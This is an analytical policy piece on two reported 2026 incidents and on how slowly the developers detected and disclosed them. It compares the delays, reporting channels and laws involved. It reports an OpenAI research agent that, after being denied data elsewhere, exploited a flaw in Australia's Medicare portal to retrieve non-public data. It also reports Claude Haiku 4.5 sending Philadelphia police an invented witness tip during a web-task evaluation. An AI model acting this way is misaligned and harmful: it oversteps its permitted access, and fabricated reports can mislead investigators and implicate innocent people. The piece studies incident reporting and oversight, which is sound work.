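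Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

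OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email.

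The email described a "security vulnerability", but OpenAI's agent had also exploited the flaw in the portal, which made this an incident as well. Services Australia's staff first checked whether the flaw was real, as they would for any researcher's report, and that routine did not require them to alert the prime minister.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). He was also angry about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to lawmakers in October. He said staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical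 counterparts (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He accepted that telling government officials directly would have been better.

The second case began on July 18, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site, where police were asking for information about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

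The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. If the police had received it, detectives might have spent time on a witness who didn't exist, or questioned an innocent person. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing a local television station, says Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28. The police said they didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

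| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | June 19 | July 18 |
| The developer knew | By August 12 | September 28 |
| The developer told the affected body | September 10 | October 7 |
| Time until the developer knew | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Time from knowing to telling | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have shortened only part of these delays. With a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have given notice at least two weeks earlier. Anthropic would have met that limit with six days to spare, yet the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Even New York's 72-hour limit would have shortened the 81-day delay in Philadelphia by only six days.

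Most of the delay came before either developer noticed what its agent had done. Governments that want prompt warnings would therefore also have to require developers to monitor agents closely or keep tests off the live internet. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. OpenAI told Australian lawmakers that it now reports data security incidents immediately.

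Both developers also had to decide what to make public. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company withheld the affected organizations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about their own case. In Australia, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The government later published a review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Affected organizations can want secrecy as much as developers do, so their consent isn't always a good test of what the public should know.

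### Which channel would have worked?

The useful way to warn the Philadelphia police was a direct message from Anthropic as soon as someone read its logs, because only those logs showed that a model had written the tip. A stranger reading the tip would have thought a person wrote it. Neither a bug bounty nor open harm reporting would have warned the police, since no outside tester was looking and the murder victim's family couldn't complain about a tip they had never seen.

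In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email reached people who could fix the flaw, but the inbox was suited to reporting a vulnerability rather than an incident. OpenAI could also have called the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, which takes reports around the clock. A call would probably have reached senior officials sooner than the email did.

The new AI laws wouldn't have filled the gap. As far as the published facts show, neither event was a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and neither model was trying to deceive its developer to escape control. Even if one had been, the report would have gone to a California office, which doesn't have to warn a health agency in Canberra. Australia's data breach law wouldn't have applied either if OpenAI's account is right, because it requires organizations to notify people only when a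 breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm.

The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by agents. According to Information Age, a new regulator could penalize companies that don't rapidly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

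The planned duty, as announced, is to notify the government. That would have covered the Medicare portal, because the government owned it. But if an agent broke into a private clinic's systems, the clinic and its patients would still depend on an official or the developer to warn them.
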